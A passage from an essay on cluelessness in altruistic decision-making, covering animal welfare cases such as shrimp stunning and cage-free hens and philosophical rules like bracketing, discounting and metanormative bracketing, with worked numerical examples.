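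Substitution doesn't always happen, though. Faunalytics' *Quantifying The Small Body Problem*, a 2025 meta-analysis of attempts to persuade people to eat fewer animal products, found no overall increase in the consumption of small animals. The results varied widely, and consumption rose in some studies. The studies also tested efforts to change people's diets, so they don't settle what happens when a welfare reform raises the price of chicken.

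Producers respond as well as consumers. Gould says local groups in Britain celebrate when they block a new chicken farm. But British demand for chicken rose by 24 per cent between 2012 and 2022 and imports almost doubled, with a growing share from Brazil and Thailand, where he says there are no welfare regulations. Limits on fishing can have opposite effects at different times. After Norway and Russia cut their cod quotas in the Barents Sea in the 1990s, stocks recovered, and in the 2010s boats caught two to three times as much as before the cuts. Someone who concludes from ten years of effects that the cuts spared fish may therefore conclude the reverse from thirty.

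Changes in farming also affect wild animals. If people eat less beef and farmers abandon pasture, more insects and other small animals may live on the land. This is bad if their lives contain more suffering than happiness, which DiGiovanni finds plausible but unclear. He worries less about abandoned cropland, because fewer insects would die painfully from pesticides. In *How does vegetarianism impact wild-animal suffering?*, Tomasik (2008) considered a dozen influences, including grazing, rainforest loss, climate change and fishing, and found it unclear whether promoting vegetarianism raises or lowers total animal suffering.

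A donation can do harm by displacing another one. Suppose you give $1,000 to charity A, which does 1 unit of good with it. If you hadn't, another donor might have given A the same amount, but she now gives it to charity B, which does 3 units of harm. If q is the chance that she would have stepped in, the expected effect of your gift is

(1 − q) × 1 − q × 3 = 1 − 4q

so the gift does harm in expectation if q is above 25 per cent. The figures are invented, but a real donor would usually have to guess q too. DiGiovanni points to a similar guess by GiveWell, which evaluates global health charities. It assumes that government money its top charities attract would otherwise do about 75 per cent as much good per dollar as GiveDirectly's cash transfers, and admits to little confidence in the figure. For health programmes, a wrong guess usually changes only how much good they do. When the money might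 otherwise go to something harmful, it can change the sign.

### DiGiovanni's three requirements

DiGiovanni calls an intervention robust to cluelessness only if it would be judged better than doing nothing by a donor who counts harmful side effects as seriously as comparable benefits, does not rely on arbitrary estimates, and allows for considerations nobody has thought of.

To show which side effects count, he imagines a charity that promotes electrical stunning of fish before slaughter. Kinder slaughter might make people complacent and lead to the mistreatment of vast numbers of digital minds in the far future, or it might widen people's moral concern and prevent that mistreatment. He would leave out both possibilities because we are clueless about them. But he would count the risk that slaughterhouse workers will often botch the stunning and cause the fish more pain, because we have as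 much reason to consider this risk as the intended benefit.

An estimate can be arbitrary even when the donor has data. In another of DiGiovanni's invented cases, advocates want to know whether an aggressive tactic would work in a campaign for insects. Across all past animal campaigns, the tactic worked 15 per cent of the time and backfired 5 per cent of the time. In the few campaigns for smaller animals, it worked 5 per cent of the time and backfired 10 per cent. If a success does as much good as a backfire does harm, the tactic looks worthwhile as long as the small-animal campaigns get less than two-thirds of the weight. Those campaigns are more relevant but fewer, and the advocates have no rule for choosing the weight. DiGiovanni also distrusts any conclusion that depends on comparing tiny probabilities, since our intuitions probably can't distinguish 0.001 from 0.0001.

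To allow for unknown effects, DiGiovanni argues that surprises are more likely when an action works through a long or complicated chain of causes. He therefore prefers quick, simple mechanisms whose results donors can observe, and projects they can stop. Some people have suggested that if farm reforms increase wild-animal suffering at first, a kinder society will eventually make up for it. DiGiovanni gives this argument less weight because the later benefit depends on a longer chain. He is concerned about how little we know about that chain, not about the delay itself, so a late benefit with a well-understood cause would keep its weight.

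He also suggests that blocking a new factory farm may be safer than reforming conditions inside one, because animals that never exist can't have bad lives. He assumes in this example that blocking the farm has no important effects elsewhere, but Gould's account of British imports shows how easily that assumption could be wrong.

He tentatively recommends making the slaughter of farmed invertebrates more humane, or at least funding research on it. Invertebrate farms use little land, so changes to them have less effect on wild animals. If their products became more expensive, buyers would mostly switch to products from larger animals, so fewer animals would die.

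### The first few minutes

Shrimp welfare is the obvious test case. Several British supermarkets have promised to stun their shrimp electrically, but a donor might not be sure that stunning helps the shrimp themselves. In the forum post *animal welfare has an evidence problem*, matthes (2026) found only two scientific studies of electric shocks on the main farmed species, one of them not yet peer-reviewed. Both tested groups of about four to six animals.

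In the earlier study, shrimp's heart activity fell sharply within seconds of entering ice slurry and recovered when they were returned to warm water five minutes later. Shocked shrimp could move again after five to ten minutes, but their heartbeat never returned to normal. In the later study, a weak shock followed by ice left more nerve activity than ice alone, while a strong shock followed by ice reduced it quickly in all four animals. From this, matthes concludes that a strong shock may add little to properly prepared ice, and that a shock without enough ice could make things worse, because the shrimp may wake up injured and then suffocate. The effect lasts only minutes, but it is still hard to judge, because shrimp can't report what they feel and their heart and nerve activity is an uncertain guide to it.

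The effects of cage-free egg farming are also hard to judge as good or bad, even over about a year. On one commercial farm in the United States, researchers found that hens in a cage-free system died at more than twice the rate of caged hens. Cynthia Schuck-Paim of the Welfare Footprint Institute, which studies animal suffering, replied to matthes that the farmer had decades of experience with cages and none with cage-free systems. She also thinks mortality is a poor measure of welfare, because a farm can keep animals alive in terrible health, and hens kept outdoors may have better lives even if predators kill more of them.

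More data on deaths won't settle this. Lewis Bollard, who funds animal charities at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), noted in the same discussion that more than 50 studies had compared mortality without a clear answer. He still thinks cage-free farming is robustly better, mainly because almost all animals like to move around and hens will go to some trouble to reach nests and perches.

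The number of hens may matter too. *The environmental cost of welfare-driven policy changes in UK egg production* (Martinic, Magrin and colleagues, 2026) finds that rules on cages could require more hens and increase total deaths. If a cage-free hen's life is still bad overall, a larger flock offsets some of the improvement. Oxford's Smith School notes that the study uses mortality data from 2009–10 and doesn't recommend a return to cages.

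Bollard says he envies people who fund bednets or cash payments, where he thinks donors can come closest to certainty that they are doing good. This seems right if we count only the people who receive the nets. A child either catches malaria or doesn't, and malaria is clearly bad for her.

### Whose welfare is in the calculation?

Near-term effects are much easier for the bednet donor to judge partly because she leaves out animals. The children she saves will eat and use land, which will affect livestock and wild animals within the children's lifetimes. DiGiovanni considers someone who supports life-saving charities in order to reduce the number of wild invertebrates, and doubts that the resulting data would ever be detailed enough to show whether the donations worked.

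People often say that ecosystems are too complicated for anyone to help wild animals without risking harm to others. Delon and Purves defend this view in *Wild Animal Suffering is Intractable*. Graham (2025) replies in *If wild animal welfare is intractable, everything is intractable* that health programmes and AI policy also affect wild animals, so someone who cares about those animals can't consistently raise this objection against wild-animal work alone.

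Glass with visible patterns, for example, stops birds from flying into windows. Such collisions may kill more than a billion birds a year in North America. A bird that avoids one might live another year or two and will eat many insects before it dies, probably killed by a predator. Graham describes four ways to handle effects like these.

A donor can choose whom to help and ignore everyone else, which Graham calls spotlighting. People who evaluate a health programme in Malawi do this when they count only its effects on Malawians. An evaluator could likewise count only the effects on birds, which would keep the research manageable. But Graham knows of no principled way to decide whom to include.

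A donor can instead start with every affected animal and set aside only the effects she is clueless about in that case. She might count the birds and the insects they eat, and leave out wider changes to the ecosystem. Graham is hopeful about formal versions of this idea, but thinks most existing ones draw the line arbitrarily.

Another approach is to put a precise probability on as many consequences as possible. When the expected value is close to zero and the estimates are rough, a little new data can reverse the decision. An organisation could then support bird-safe glass one month and oppose it the next, and it would achieve little and lose its supporters.

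Finally, a donor can look for projects that leave wild populations unchanged, such as stunning wild-caught fish that boats would have killed anyway, or using fertility control instead of poison on island rodents. Few projects in any field pass this test, and Graham worries that those that do will bring only small improvements.

Graham doesn't endorse any of the four. The argument succeeds against people who count only humans when they assess a health charity but demand that wild-animal charities account for every species. It doesn't show that any particular wild-animal project does good. DiGiovanni agrees about consistency, but he also proposes a test that some projects could pass and others fail. He essentially sets aside the effects we are clueless about and judges the rest strictly.

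### What makes an effect judgeable?

The cases so far differ in how long the effect takes, how complicated its causes are, how many kinds of being it affects and how good the feedback is:

| Effect | Time | What people can observe | Is the sign clear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bednets on children at risk | Months to years | Illness and deaths | Yes |
| Bednets on wild insects | Years to decades | Very little | No |
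| Stunning on shrimp | Minutes | Movement, heart and nerve activity | No |
| Cage-free housing on hens | About a year | Deaths, injuries and preferences | Disputed |
| Nuclear waste on radioactivity near the site | 300 years | Rates of decay | Yes |

Elapsed time explains little of the pattern. Predictions about a single project usually get worse with time, but that doesn't help to rank a shrimp farm against a waste store. Complexity explains more, since radioactive decay is a simpler process than a food market. But it doesn't explain the case of the shrimp, where the whole process takes place in one small animal.

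Counting more kinds of beings makes it harder to judge whether an action is good or bad. Suppose a reform has a well-measured benefit of 10, and its effect on each of several other species could be anything from −1 to +1. With five such species, the total is between 5 and 15, so the reform is clearly good. With twelve, the total is between −2 and 22, so the reform could be bad overall. Adding even one species can create this uncertainty if its population is large, as with insects.

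Good feedback, such as from a randomised trial, can overcome much of the complexity, but only if it measures what matters. Counting deaths works for malaria because nearly everyone agrees that a child's death is bad, but counting dead hens doesn't show how the living ones feel. So near-term effects are easier to judge when someone can measure the outcome, knows whether it is good and can check the main side effects, which isn't the case for many near-term projects.

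Fast progress in AI could also shorten the period over which advocates can predict effects. Lizka and Ben_West (2025), in *A shallow review of what transformative AI means for animal welfare*, argue that if AI transforms the economy, a food company may no longer honour its promise to buy cage-free eggs, and the company or the cages may no longer exist. They would give almost no weight to effects after such a change unless there is a specific reason to expect them to last. An existing model estimated that these promises stay relevant for 37 years. An alternative that allows for AI, using a hazard rate of about 10 per cent a year, gives 9 years. They wrote the review in about two days and don't strongly endorse the alternative estimate.

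### The cost of a strict test

Requiring an action to be good on every reasonable estimate protects a donor from doing harm, but may also prevent her from learning. *The Learning Trap* (dan.pandori, 2026) presents a simulation of this problem. The AI model Claude Fable 5 designed the simulation and wrote the essay, and dan.pandori reports reproducing the results.

At each of 500 steps, an agent can try one of ten interventions or do nothing, which is worth zero. About half the interventions are harmful on average. Trying one produces a noisy measurement of its value. One agent starts with a single probability distribution for each intervention and updates it in the standard way. Two others each have a set of probability functions, called a credal set, in which the expected value of each intervention ranges from −1.5 to +1.5. The cautious one acts only if an intervention's expected value is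 above zero on every function in the set. The other picks at random from the options that aren't clearly worse than another option.

Over 300 runs, the agent with precise probabilities gained about 661 on average and the random picker about 670, a difference that could easily be chance. The cautious agent gained nothing. Its lowest estimate for every intervention was −1.5, so it never acted, collected no data and never revised the estimate.

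The assumptions guarantee this last result, and one run would have shown it as well as 300. They also make it easy to escape. If the cautious agent had tried an intervention n times with an average result of m, its most pessimistic estimate would have been

(n × m − 6) / (n + 4)

For an intervention that averages 1, this is positive after seven trials. Allowing a few experiments, or looking at somebody else's results, would have ended the deadlock with more than 490 steps remaining.

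The simulation also assumes that every trial measures what matters, that mistakes are small, and that the agent can stop at once. Shrimp stunning fails the first condition, and releasing a new species into the wild would fail the last. In a second simulation, the agents get one choice and no feedback, and the essay concedes that acting on a precise guess then does no better than tossing a coin.

In a third model, the value of learning depends on the horizon. Familiar work yields 1 a step. A new field yields 2 a step with probability p, but otherwise causes a single loss of 50, after which the agent returns to familiar work. Over T steps, trying the new field is better if p is above 51/(T + 51). An agent that can say only that p is between 0.15 and 0.9 should try it if there are at least 290 steps. With 100 steps, the threshold is 0.34, which is inside the agent's range, so the agent is clueless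 about which option is better.

DiGiovanni replied that we don't know how much time we have, and that trying something reveals some new considerations but may not reveal all those that could change whether we judge it good or bad. He also said he had never recommended inaction, because someone who is clueless has no more impartial reason to do nothing than to act. This answers the charge that his view implies that people should stay at home. But his three requirements use doing nothing as the baseline for each project, so a funder who paid only for projects that had already met them would behave much like the cautious agent.

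The funder can avoid this by using different standards for trying a project and for expanding it. A small trial that she can stop needs only to limit the risk of harm and measure something that bears on welfare, while a worldwide campaign should meet something closer to DiGiovanni's test. His preference for testable projects also supports this approach, and matthes wants new money for animal welfare to go to research before anyone expands existing work. Bollard supports more research too, and says his organisation has spent over $20 million on it, but he thinks that waiting for much greater confidence would do too much harm. If he is right about cages, every year of delay leaves another flock of hens in them.

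## Can we leave out only the effects we are clueless about?

Cut-offs and discount rates weight an effect by its date, but several effects in the previous section were hard to judge although they came within a year, or even within minutes. Kollin and colleagues propose a rule called bracketing, under which a chooser leaves out the effects she is clueless about, whenever they happen, and counts all the others at full weight. They describe two versions and reject one.

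### What a discount rate would have to do

In the donation case, the expected value of bednets is between −60 and 15 and that of granting a wish is 6, so the donor is clueless about which is better. If she leaves out future people, bednets are better by 10 to 1.

A high enough discount rate leads to the same choice. On the probability function least favourable to the nets, they are better by 9 for the two children and worse by 75 for future people. If w is the weight on future people, the nets are better on every function as long as

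9 − 75w > 0

so w has to be below 0.12, the limit given in the first section. The weight takes 72 years to fall that low at a rate of 3 per cent and about 213 years at 1 per cent.

To choose a discount rate on this basis, the donor would need to know roughly when the resources might run out and how much future people would lose. If they stood to lose a thousand times more, the weight on their losses would have to be below 0.00012, which takes about 907 years to reach at a rate of 1 per cent. With bracketing, once she has left an effect out, its size and date make no difference.

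Kollin and colleagues reject discounting here mainly because earlier effects can be more obscure than later ones, as with the nuclear plant, whose political effects are harder to predict than those of its waste. Suppose a safer waste store would prevent a harm of 5 units 300 years from now, but building it would affect local politics over the next decade, with a value anywhere from −40 to 40. No discount rate helps, because any rate shrinks the predictable harm far more than the unpredictable political effects. Bracketing leaves out the political effects and so favours the safer store. Ignoring very unlikely outcomes would fail for a similar reason, since a risk of depletion somewhere between 30 and 80 per cent is obscure but not unlikely.

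### Two ways to bracket

Let V(a, G, P) be the expected total value of option a to a group G on the probability function P. One option is better for G than another if its value is at least as high on every P in the credal set and higher on at least one. The two are equally good for G if their values match on every P. Otherwise, the chooser is clueless about G.

In bottom-up bracketing, she considers the beneficiaries one at a time, keeps those she is not clueless about, and compares the options for that group:

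C = {i : she is not clueless about i}

a ranks above b if a is better for C

In top-down bracketing, she looks for the largest groups for which she can compare the options. A bracket-set is any group she is not clueless about, and it is maximal if no larger bracket-set contains it. If M₁, M₂, … are all the maximal bracket-sets, then

a ranks above b if a is at least as good for every M and better for at least one

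If two maximal bracket-sets favour different options, top-down bracketing gives no ranking.

### Unknown direction or unknown size?

Kollin and colleagues apply both versions to the donation case and conclude that the donor should buy the nets. Their published figures don't quite support this. If she grants the wish, the probability of depletion is 0.3, and if she buys nets, it is between 0.3 and 0.8. The nets are therefore worth between −70 and 5 to future people, while the wish is worth 5. The nets are never better for future people and usually worse, so by the paper's definition the wish is better for them and the donor is not clueless about them.

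With these figures, bottom-up bracketing keeps all three beneficiaries, so the total is as unclear as before. Top-down bracketing gives two maximal bracket-sets with opposite results. The nets are better if we count only the two children, but the wish is better if we count only the child with a wish and future people.

Starting the range at 0.2 instead of 0.3 fixes the problem. The nets are then worth between −70 and 20 to future people, who might gain or lose from them, so both versions leave future people out and choose the nets. The new range also fits the story better, since a larger population might speed up technical progress as well as use up resources. The discounting threshold stays at 0.12 because it depends only on the top of the range.

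The slip matters because bracketing leaves out effects that might be good or bad, but keeps a harm of known direction even if nobody can say how large it is. Someone who is sure that a flight will harm people through climate change can't leave those people out just because estimates of the damage vary widely.

### An option that is worse whatever happens

Kollin and colleagues reject bottom-up bracketing because it can choose an option that is certain to do less good. Suppose a funder has to choose between irrigation schemes A and B for three farmers. She has no idea how likely a wet year is, so her credal set includes every probability from 0 to 1. (The farmers are invented, but the figures are the paper's.)

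| Scheme and weather | Farmer 1 | Farmer 2 | Farmer 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, wet year | 1 | 10 | 0 | 11 |
| A, dry year | 1 | 0 | 10 | 11 |
| B, wet year | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| B, dry year | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

Farmer 1 does better with A in any weather. Farmer 2 does better with A in a wet year and B in a dry one, and the reverse is true for farmer 3. The funder is clueless about the effects on farmers 2 and 3 taken separately, so bottom-up bracketing leaves both out and favours A, which gives farmer 1 one extra unit. But B produces 20 units in total in either kind of year, while A produces only 11.

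Top-down bracketing picks B. The funder isn't clueless about the three farmers together, so they form the only maximal bracket-set. Whenever the total under every probability function supports the same answer, top-down bracketing gives that answer too.

The bottom-up version still fails if we check the total first and use it only when the total is unclear. Kollin and colleagues show this by adding a farmer 4, who might gain or lose up to 100 from B. The total is now unclear, so the patched rule leaves out farmers 2, 3 and 4 and picks A again. Top-down bracketing leaves out only farmer 4 and still picks B.

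But top-down bracketing has an odd result too. Suppose we replace farmer 4 with an exact copy of farmer 1, and one agency looks after farmers 1 and 2 while another looks after farmer 3 and the copy. Each agency is clueless about its pair as a whole, so it leaves out one farmer and picks A for the sake of the other. A single agency responsible for all four would pick B, which produces 20 instead of 12. Kollin and colleagues accept this result because farmers 2 and 3 provide a strong reason for B only when someone considers them together. But donors who each specialise in one group can then all follow the rule and together do less good than a donor who considers everyone.

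Some still prefer the bottom-up version. *Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026), an entry in the 2026 Cluelessness Critiques essay competition, defends it as a person-centred response. On this view, reasons come from what each person stands to gain or lose, as far as we can tell in advance, and the total has no importance of its own. Farmers 2 and 3 then have no objection to A before anyone knows the weather, and only farmer 1 has a definite interest in the choice.

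This is a coherent account of whose interests count, but its verdict is fragile. If farmers 2 and 3 agreed to share their harvests equally, each would get 5 from A and 10 from B in any weather. Both would then favour B, so bottom-up bracketing would reverse the funder's decision and choose B, even though the agreement changes neither the weather nor the total harvest.

### Rankings that go in circles

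Both versions can rank A above B, B above C, and C above A. In the paper's example, A, B and C are certain to be worth 2, 1 and 0 to the first of two people. Their value to the second person depends on an event that could have any probability from 0 to 1. If the event happens, they are worth 2, 20 and 10 to this person, and if it doesn't, they are worth 10, 2 and 20. The table gives the difference in expected value across the credal set.

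| Comparison | First person | Second person | Both together | Ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A minus B | 1 | −18 to 8 | −17 to 9 | A |
| B minus C | 1 | −18 to 10 | −17 to 11 | B |
| C minus A | −2 | 8 to 10 | 6 to 8 | C |

In the first two comparisons, the chooser is clueless about the effects on the second person, so she decides based only on the effects on the first. In the last comparison, she can compare the options for both people, and the second person's gain from C outweighs the first person's loss. The ranking goes in a circle because she leaves out different people in different comparisons.

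Some philosophers, including Broome, argue that the meaning of "better than" rules out cycles. Kollin and colleagues reply that they can present bracketing as a theory of which option to choose when only two are available, rather than a theory of which option is better.

We still need a way to choose among all three options, since each ranks below another. They suggest a rule from voting theory that excludes an option only if another option beats it and everything it beats. The rule excludes none of the options in the circle, so all three are permissible. If we add a version of A that is slightly worse for both people, the rule excludes that version, because A beats it and also beats B, the only option it beats.

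A third objection is that an agent with circular rankings can give up value for nothing, in what philosophers call a value pump. Suppose the agent has A. Someone offers to exchange it for A−, which is slightly worse for both people, then for B, and then for C, stopping as soon as the agent accepts an offer.

An agent that plans backwards from the last offer knows it would accept C at the end, because C ranks above A. The second offer is therefore a choice between B now and C later, and the agent would take B. This makes the first offer a choice between A− now and B later. A− ranks above B, just as A does, so the agent takes A−, although it could have kept A by refusing every offer.

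Kollin and colleagues reply with a version of top-down bracketing for whole plans. The agent first rules out any plan that would at some point mean choosing one outcome when another that the agent could realistically reach has a higher total on every probability function. This rules out keeping A, because C has a higher total on every function, and it rules out A− for the same reason. The remaining plans end in B or C, and bracketing favours B for the sake of the first person, so the agent refuses A− and accepts B.

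The first step, based on the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz's idea of "wise choice", removes every plan that gives up value for nothing, so this kind of pump can't work. But the agent now takes B even though it ranks A− above B when comparing just the two. Kollin and colleagues say that the consequentialist comparison of totals has to come first, as it does in top-down bracketing generally. Their reply is consistent, but it makes the pairwise rankings a less reliable guide to what the theory recommends in practice, because most choices are part of a longer series.

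They also suspect that this version sometimes fails to recommend gathering information when it should. In the repaired donation case, the donor can fund a study, at a cost of 0.5 to herself, that will reveal whether the nets raise the probability of depletion to 0.8 or lower it to 0.2. If the study shows that they raise it, she will grant the wish instead, which improves the total by 66. The study is therefore worth its cost on any probability function that gives this result a probability above about 0.8 per cent.

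However, her credal set also includes functions on which bad news is practically impossible, so she is clueless about whether to fund the study or buy the nets immediately. Top-down bracketing doesn't help, because everyone except the donor forms a maximal bracket-set in favour of the study, while the donor and the two children form one against it. The theory gives her no reason to fund the study, though most people would consider it a bargain.

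### Does cluelessness leave a tie to break?

The philosopher Brian Hedden objects to Super-Strong Pareto, the principle that an option is better overall if it is better for someone and worse for nobody, even if it is neither better, worse nor equally good for some other people. Bottom-up bracketing satisfies this principle. Top-down bracketing doesn't always satisfy it, but Hedden's objection threatens both approaches.

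Hedden argues that the principle misunderstands how reasons combine. When two options are exactly equal for one person, that person's reasons cancel out, and a small benefit to somebody else can decide the matter. But when the options are not comparable for that person, the reasons have not cancelled out. Hedden writes that "there was no tie to be broken", so a benefit to somebody else need not decide the matter.

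In the repaired donation case, for example, the nets are somewhere between 75 worse and 15 better for future people than the wish. If we add a bonus of 1 to the nets' effect on future people, the range becomes 74 worse to 16 better, and the donor is as clueless as before. If the two gifts had been exactly equal for future people, the same bonus would have made the nets better for them. So the effects on future people don't balance, and Hedden would ask why the donor may treat them as if they did.

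Kollin and colleagues answer that this begs the question. Hedden assumes a particular model of how reasons combine, and bracketing is a rival model in which a person provides no reason either way if the chooser is clueless about them. They point out that the philosopher Katie Steele reached a similar conclusion about a related argument, at least until someone offers a more compelling principle. They accept that they still have to justify their own model, and argue that it handles cases of cluelessness well and agrees with common sense.

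The reply succeeds as a defence, but it leaves the theory dependent on intuitions about cases, and those intuitions vary. Suppose a sniper has no idea whether her shot would kill a bystander or stop a gunman threatening a crowd. She knows only that the recoil will hurt her shoulder. If she leaves out the effects of where the bullet might land, the pain is the only effect left to consider, so she shouldn't shoot. Many people who would buy the bednets will find this absurd, although the two arguments have the same form.

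### Persons, moments or regions?

The sniper's answer also depends on how she divides up the effects. If she treats all the bullet's possible effects as a single unit, she is clueless about that unit and leaves it out. If she considers people separately, the shot can only help the crowd and can only harm the bystander. She then isn't clueless about the effects on either, but their interests conflict, so top-down bracketing gives no answer.

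Kollin and colleagues leave open what counts as a "beneficiary", but suggest that it should perhaps be a short episode in a person's life instead of a whole life. To see what difference this makes, suppose a walker can save herself some trouble, worth 1, by leaving broken glass in a field. In ten years the glass will cut a child's foot, a harm of 5. The injury will also change the rest of the child's life in ways worth anything from −20 to 20.

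If the units are whole lives, the total effect on the child is between −25 and 15. The walker is clueless about the child, so she excludes him and leaves the glass in the field. If the units are episodes, she excludes only the rest of the child's life. The cut still counts, so leaving the glass is worse by 4, and she should pick it up. Impartial Partially starts from whole persons but allows moments to be used instead. That seems wise, since hardly anyone would accept that an injury stops mattering because its later consequences are unclear.

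Future people create a different problem for persons as units, because almost any action changes who is born. Suppose each gift would lead to a different billion happy people being alive in 2300. If we count never existing as worth 0 to a person, the nets are better for the billion who would exist if the donor chose the nets, and the wish is better for the other billion. Each billion belongs to a maximal bracket-set, and these sets favour different gifts, so the donor gets no answer. Most moments in the far future raise the same difficulty, because they belong to people who will exist only if she makes a particular choice.

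Impartial Partially replies that having no answer may be correct. In one of its examples, an action saves Mel from malaria, a gain of 5, but also has an unknown probability, anywhere from 0 to 1, of bringing about Alice's life of suffering, which is worth −10. The expected total is therefore somewhere between −5 and 5. Mel has a definite interest in the action and Alice has a definite interest against it, so either choice is permissible. This is reasonable for a single Alice, but if nearly every real action affects the existence of vast numbers of people in both directions, the theory will hardly ever settle what a donor should do.

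Using regions of space and time as the units avoids much of this trouble. A town in 2300 will have some residents whichever gift the donor chooses, and she has no idea which choice will make life there better. She therefore leaves out the town as a whole, even though each possible resident has a definite interest in the choice that would lead to their birth. Top-down bracketing is then much more likely to recommend the nets.

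The drawback is that regions have no moral importance in themselves. In *Bracketing cluelessness: A new theory of altruistic decision-making* (2025), Clifton, one of the four who proposed the rule, counts the choice of units among its main difficulties. He is open to the view that regions are the best available choice, and notes that theories for comparing worlds with infinitely many people face a similar dilemma. The result also depends on the size of the regions. A region as large as a village contains both the child under the net and the insects nearby, so if the donor is clueless about the effects on the insects, she may have to leave out the effects on the child too. Smaller regions would let her count the child.

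### Neartermism without a date

Kollin and colleagues think bracketing favours neartermism because we are generally more clueless about later effects than about earlier ones. But the rule has no built-in horizon, so it counts the waste store's effect in 300 years and leaves out its political effects in the next decade, which we are clueless about. If researchers later learn how the store affects politics, those effects will count too, at full weight. With a sliding horizon, an effect starts to count because time has passed, whether or not anyone understands it any better.

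For the same reason, bracketing doesn't rule out longtermism. If some action were robustly beneficial for a large part of the far future, that part would belong in the bracket, and its trillions of lives could easily outweigh the children alive today. The case for neartermism still depends on the earlier argument that attempts to influence lock-in events are too likely to backfire or to have effects nobody has thought of. Kollin and colleagues mention that even publicizing catastrophic risks may backfire by showing people who want to do harm how to do it. They also appeal to philosophers of science, who have found no principled way to assign a probability to theories nobody has thought of yet.

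Even if the donor leaves out the far future, she might still support work on long-term risks for the sake of people alive now. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, spending $1 billion on AI safety lowers the chance of a catastrophe as bad as extinction by one in 100,000. With about 8 billion people alive today, that saves 80,000 of them in expectation, at $12,500 each. Bednets save a life for about $4,000, so they save roughly three times as many lives per dollar, but a modest change in the uncertain AI figures would reverse the ranking. The donor would also have to be confident that the AI work helps at all.

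She also can't leave out every side effect of the nets. The children they save may grow up to eat meat. If she is sure that this would harm farmed animals, she has to take those animals into account, even if she is far from knowing how many there would be. If their suffering could outweigh the benefit to the children, two maximal bracket-sets may give different verdicts, in which case bracketing won't support the nets. Clifton, too, warns that people who use bracketing still have to think about such effects.

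Bracketing also makes the answer depend on what people choose to study. If nobody funds research on how a farming method affects fish, those effects may stay unclear enough to leave out, which makes the method look better than it should. An industry could benefit from discouraging the research. A cut-off at least treats well-studied and neglected groups alike. A donor who uses bracketing should therefore ask why she is clueless about an effect and whether affordable research would help, although the study example shows that paying for it won't always be the right choice according to the theory.

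### Bracketing across moral theories

Cluelessness can extend to choices that seem obvious. In *Resolving radical cluelessness with metanormative bracketing*, DiGiovanni (2025) imagines someone deciding whether to kick a puppy. An onlooker who works on AI safety might be so shocked that she works harder, which might raise or lower the chance of human extinction. An impartial consequentialist who is clueless about such effects can't say that kicking the puppy is worse than leaving it alone.

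Most people would reply that other moral theories condemn the kick. A standard way to combine theories is to multiply each one's verdict by how much we believe it and add up the results. Suppose someone gives 90 per cent of her belief to a consequentialist theory on which the kick is worth anything from −1,000 to 1,000, and 10 per cent to a theory on which it violates her conscience and is worth −10. The combined value is between −901 and 899. Adding a clear verdict to an unclear one has left her just as clueless. (These figures are invented.)

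DiGiovanni proposes applying top-down bracketing to moral theories instead of beneficiaries. The chooser looks for the largest groups of theories whose combined verdict is clear and does what they recommend. In this example, she leaves out the consequentialist theory and doesn't kick the puppy. She could reach the same result by counting how many theories permit each action, but that count ignores how wrong an action is under each theory. With bracketing, she can still give more weight to theories on which more is at stake, as long as their verdicts are clear.

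The problem of units returns in a milder form, because someone has to decide what counts as a single theory. DiGiovanni describes an engineer, Elena, who discovers a dangerous flaw and can either leak it to the press or report it internally. She divides her belief between a slightly partial form of consequentialism and virtue ethics. If she counts these as two theories, both actions are permissible. If she splits each of them in two, for example by separating a virtue ethics that puts honesty first from one that puts loyalty first, only one is permissible, even though her beliefs haven't changed. She could insist that a verdict hold under every reasonable way of dividing up the theories, but then more of her choices would have no answer. This requirement would still rule out obvious wrongs such as kicking puppies, because hardly any theory with a clear verdict approves of them.

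DiGiovanni thinks it plausible, but not certain, that this approach favours neartermism. He expects longtermists to object that their theories also deserve some belief, and that far more is at stake if those theories are right. If someone gives 1 per cent of her belief to a theory on which a longtermist project is worth a million, and 10 per cent to one on which a malaria programme is worth 10, weighting each value by her belief favours the project by 10,000 to 1. DiGiovanni answers that the two values don't belong on the same scale, because the reasons behind the million are much weaker. He says a 50 per cent probability that a fair coin will land heads has better support than a 50 per cent probability that AI will disempower humanity.

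The difference in support is real, but DiGiovanni gives no method for converting it into a weight. Someone who finds the longtermist's reasons only a little weaker could accept his whole framework and still prioritize the far future. He concedes that this wouldn't be obviously unreasonable. He also gives little weight to bracketing over beneficiaries, though he helped develop it, because nobody has yet found a satisfactory choice of units.

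## Can any particular cut-off be justified?

A donor who can't compare the total effects of two actions might compare only the effects she can assess. Bracketing is one formal way to choose those effects, and other writers have defended less exact limits. DiGiovanni's main objection to such limits is that each must be set at a particular point, and moving that point can change whether an action is judged good or bad.

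### A small weight on a limited view

*A virtue-based approach to reducing suffering given long-term cluelessness* restates an argument from an earlier essay by Vinding. Even if we are clueless about the long term, which he doubts, we can still get clear guidance from some consequentialist views. Suppose someone gives 95 per cent of her moral belief to unrestricted consequentialism and 5 per cent to scope-adjusted consequentialism, which counts only some of an action's consequences. Vinding mostly has in mind the consequences we can realistically estimate and influence. When she is clueless about the total effects, she gets no guidance from the unrestricted view, so she can act on the scope-adjusted one. The same would be true if she gave the scope-adjusted view only 0.1 per cent, because she would still have no conflicting guidance to weigh against it.

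The argument fails if she multiplies each view's verdict by its weight and adds the results, because adding a clear verdict to an unclear one would leave her just as clueless, as in the puppy example from the previous section. Vinding therefore needs a rule that ignores views with no verdict. DiGiovanni agrees that if one view permits both options and all the others permit only the same one, he would choose that option, however little weight those other views have.

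Vinding gives several reasons for giving the limited view at least a little credence. Most people would relieve intense suffering in front of them without knowing the effects over centuries, and he thinks whatever makes this right plausibly extends to less immediate effects that we can foresee. He also appeals to the principle that "ought implies can", so nobody has a duty to do the impossible. If we can't deliberately shape the very long run, we have no duty to do so, or at most a weaker one.

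That principle removes a duty, but it doesn't show that the remaining effects are enough to act on. An investor who can see only half of a company's accounts isn't to blame for missing the other half, but that doesn't mean she should buy shares because the half she sees looks good. The emergency is a more persuasive case, but someone who helps in one may be acting from compassion or a duty of rescue, so her confidence need not come from a view about which consequences count.

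### How limited is limited?

Vinding's earlier essay illustrates the idea with two toy models that discount the future exponentially. In one, population grows by the same amount each year, and 99 per cent of the value we can expect to influence falls within 700 years. In the other, people spread into space, population grows with the cube of time, and virtually all the value falls within 10,000 years.

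The 700-year model's result implies a discount rate of roughly 0.66 to 0.95 per cent a year, depending on how fast the population grows relative to its starting size. The 10,000-year model's result implies a rate of about 0.1 per cent a year, if "virtually all" means 99 per cent and growth is purely cubic.

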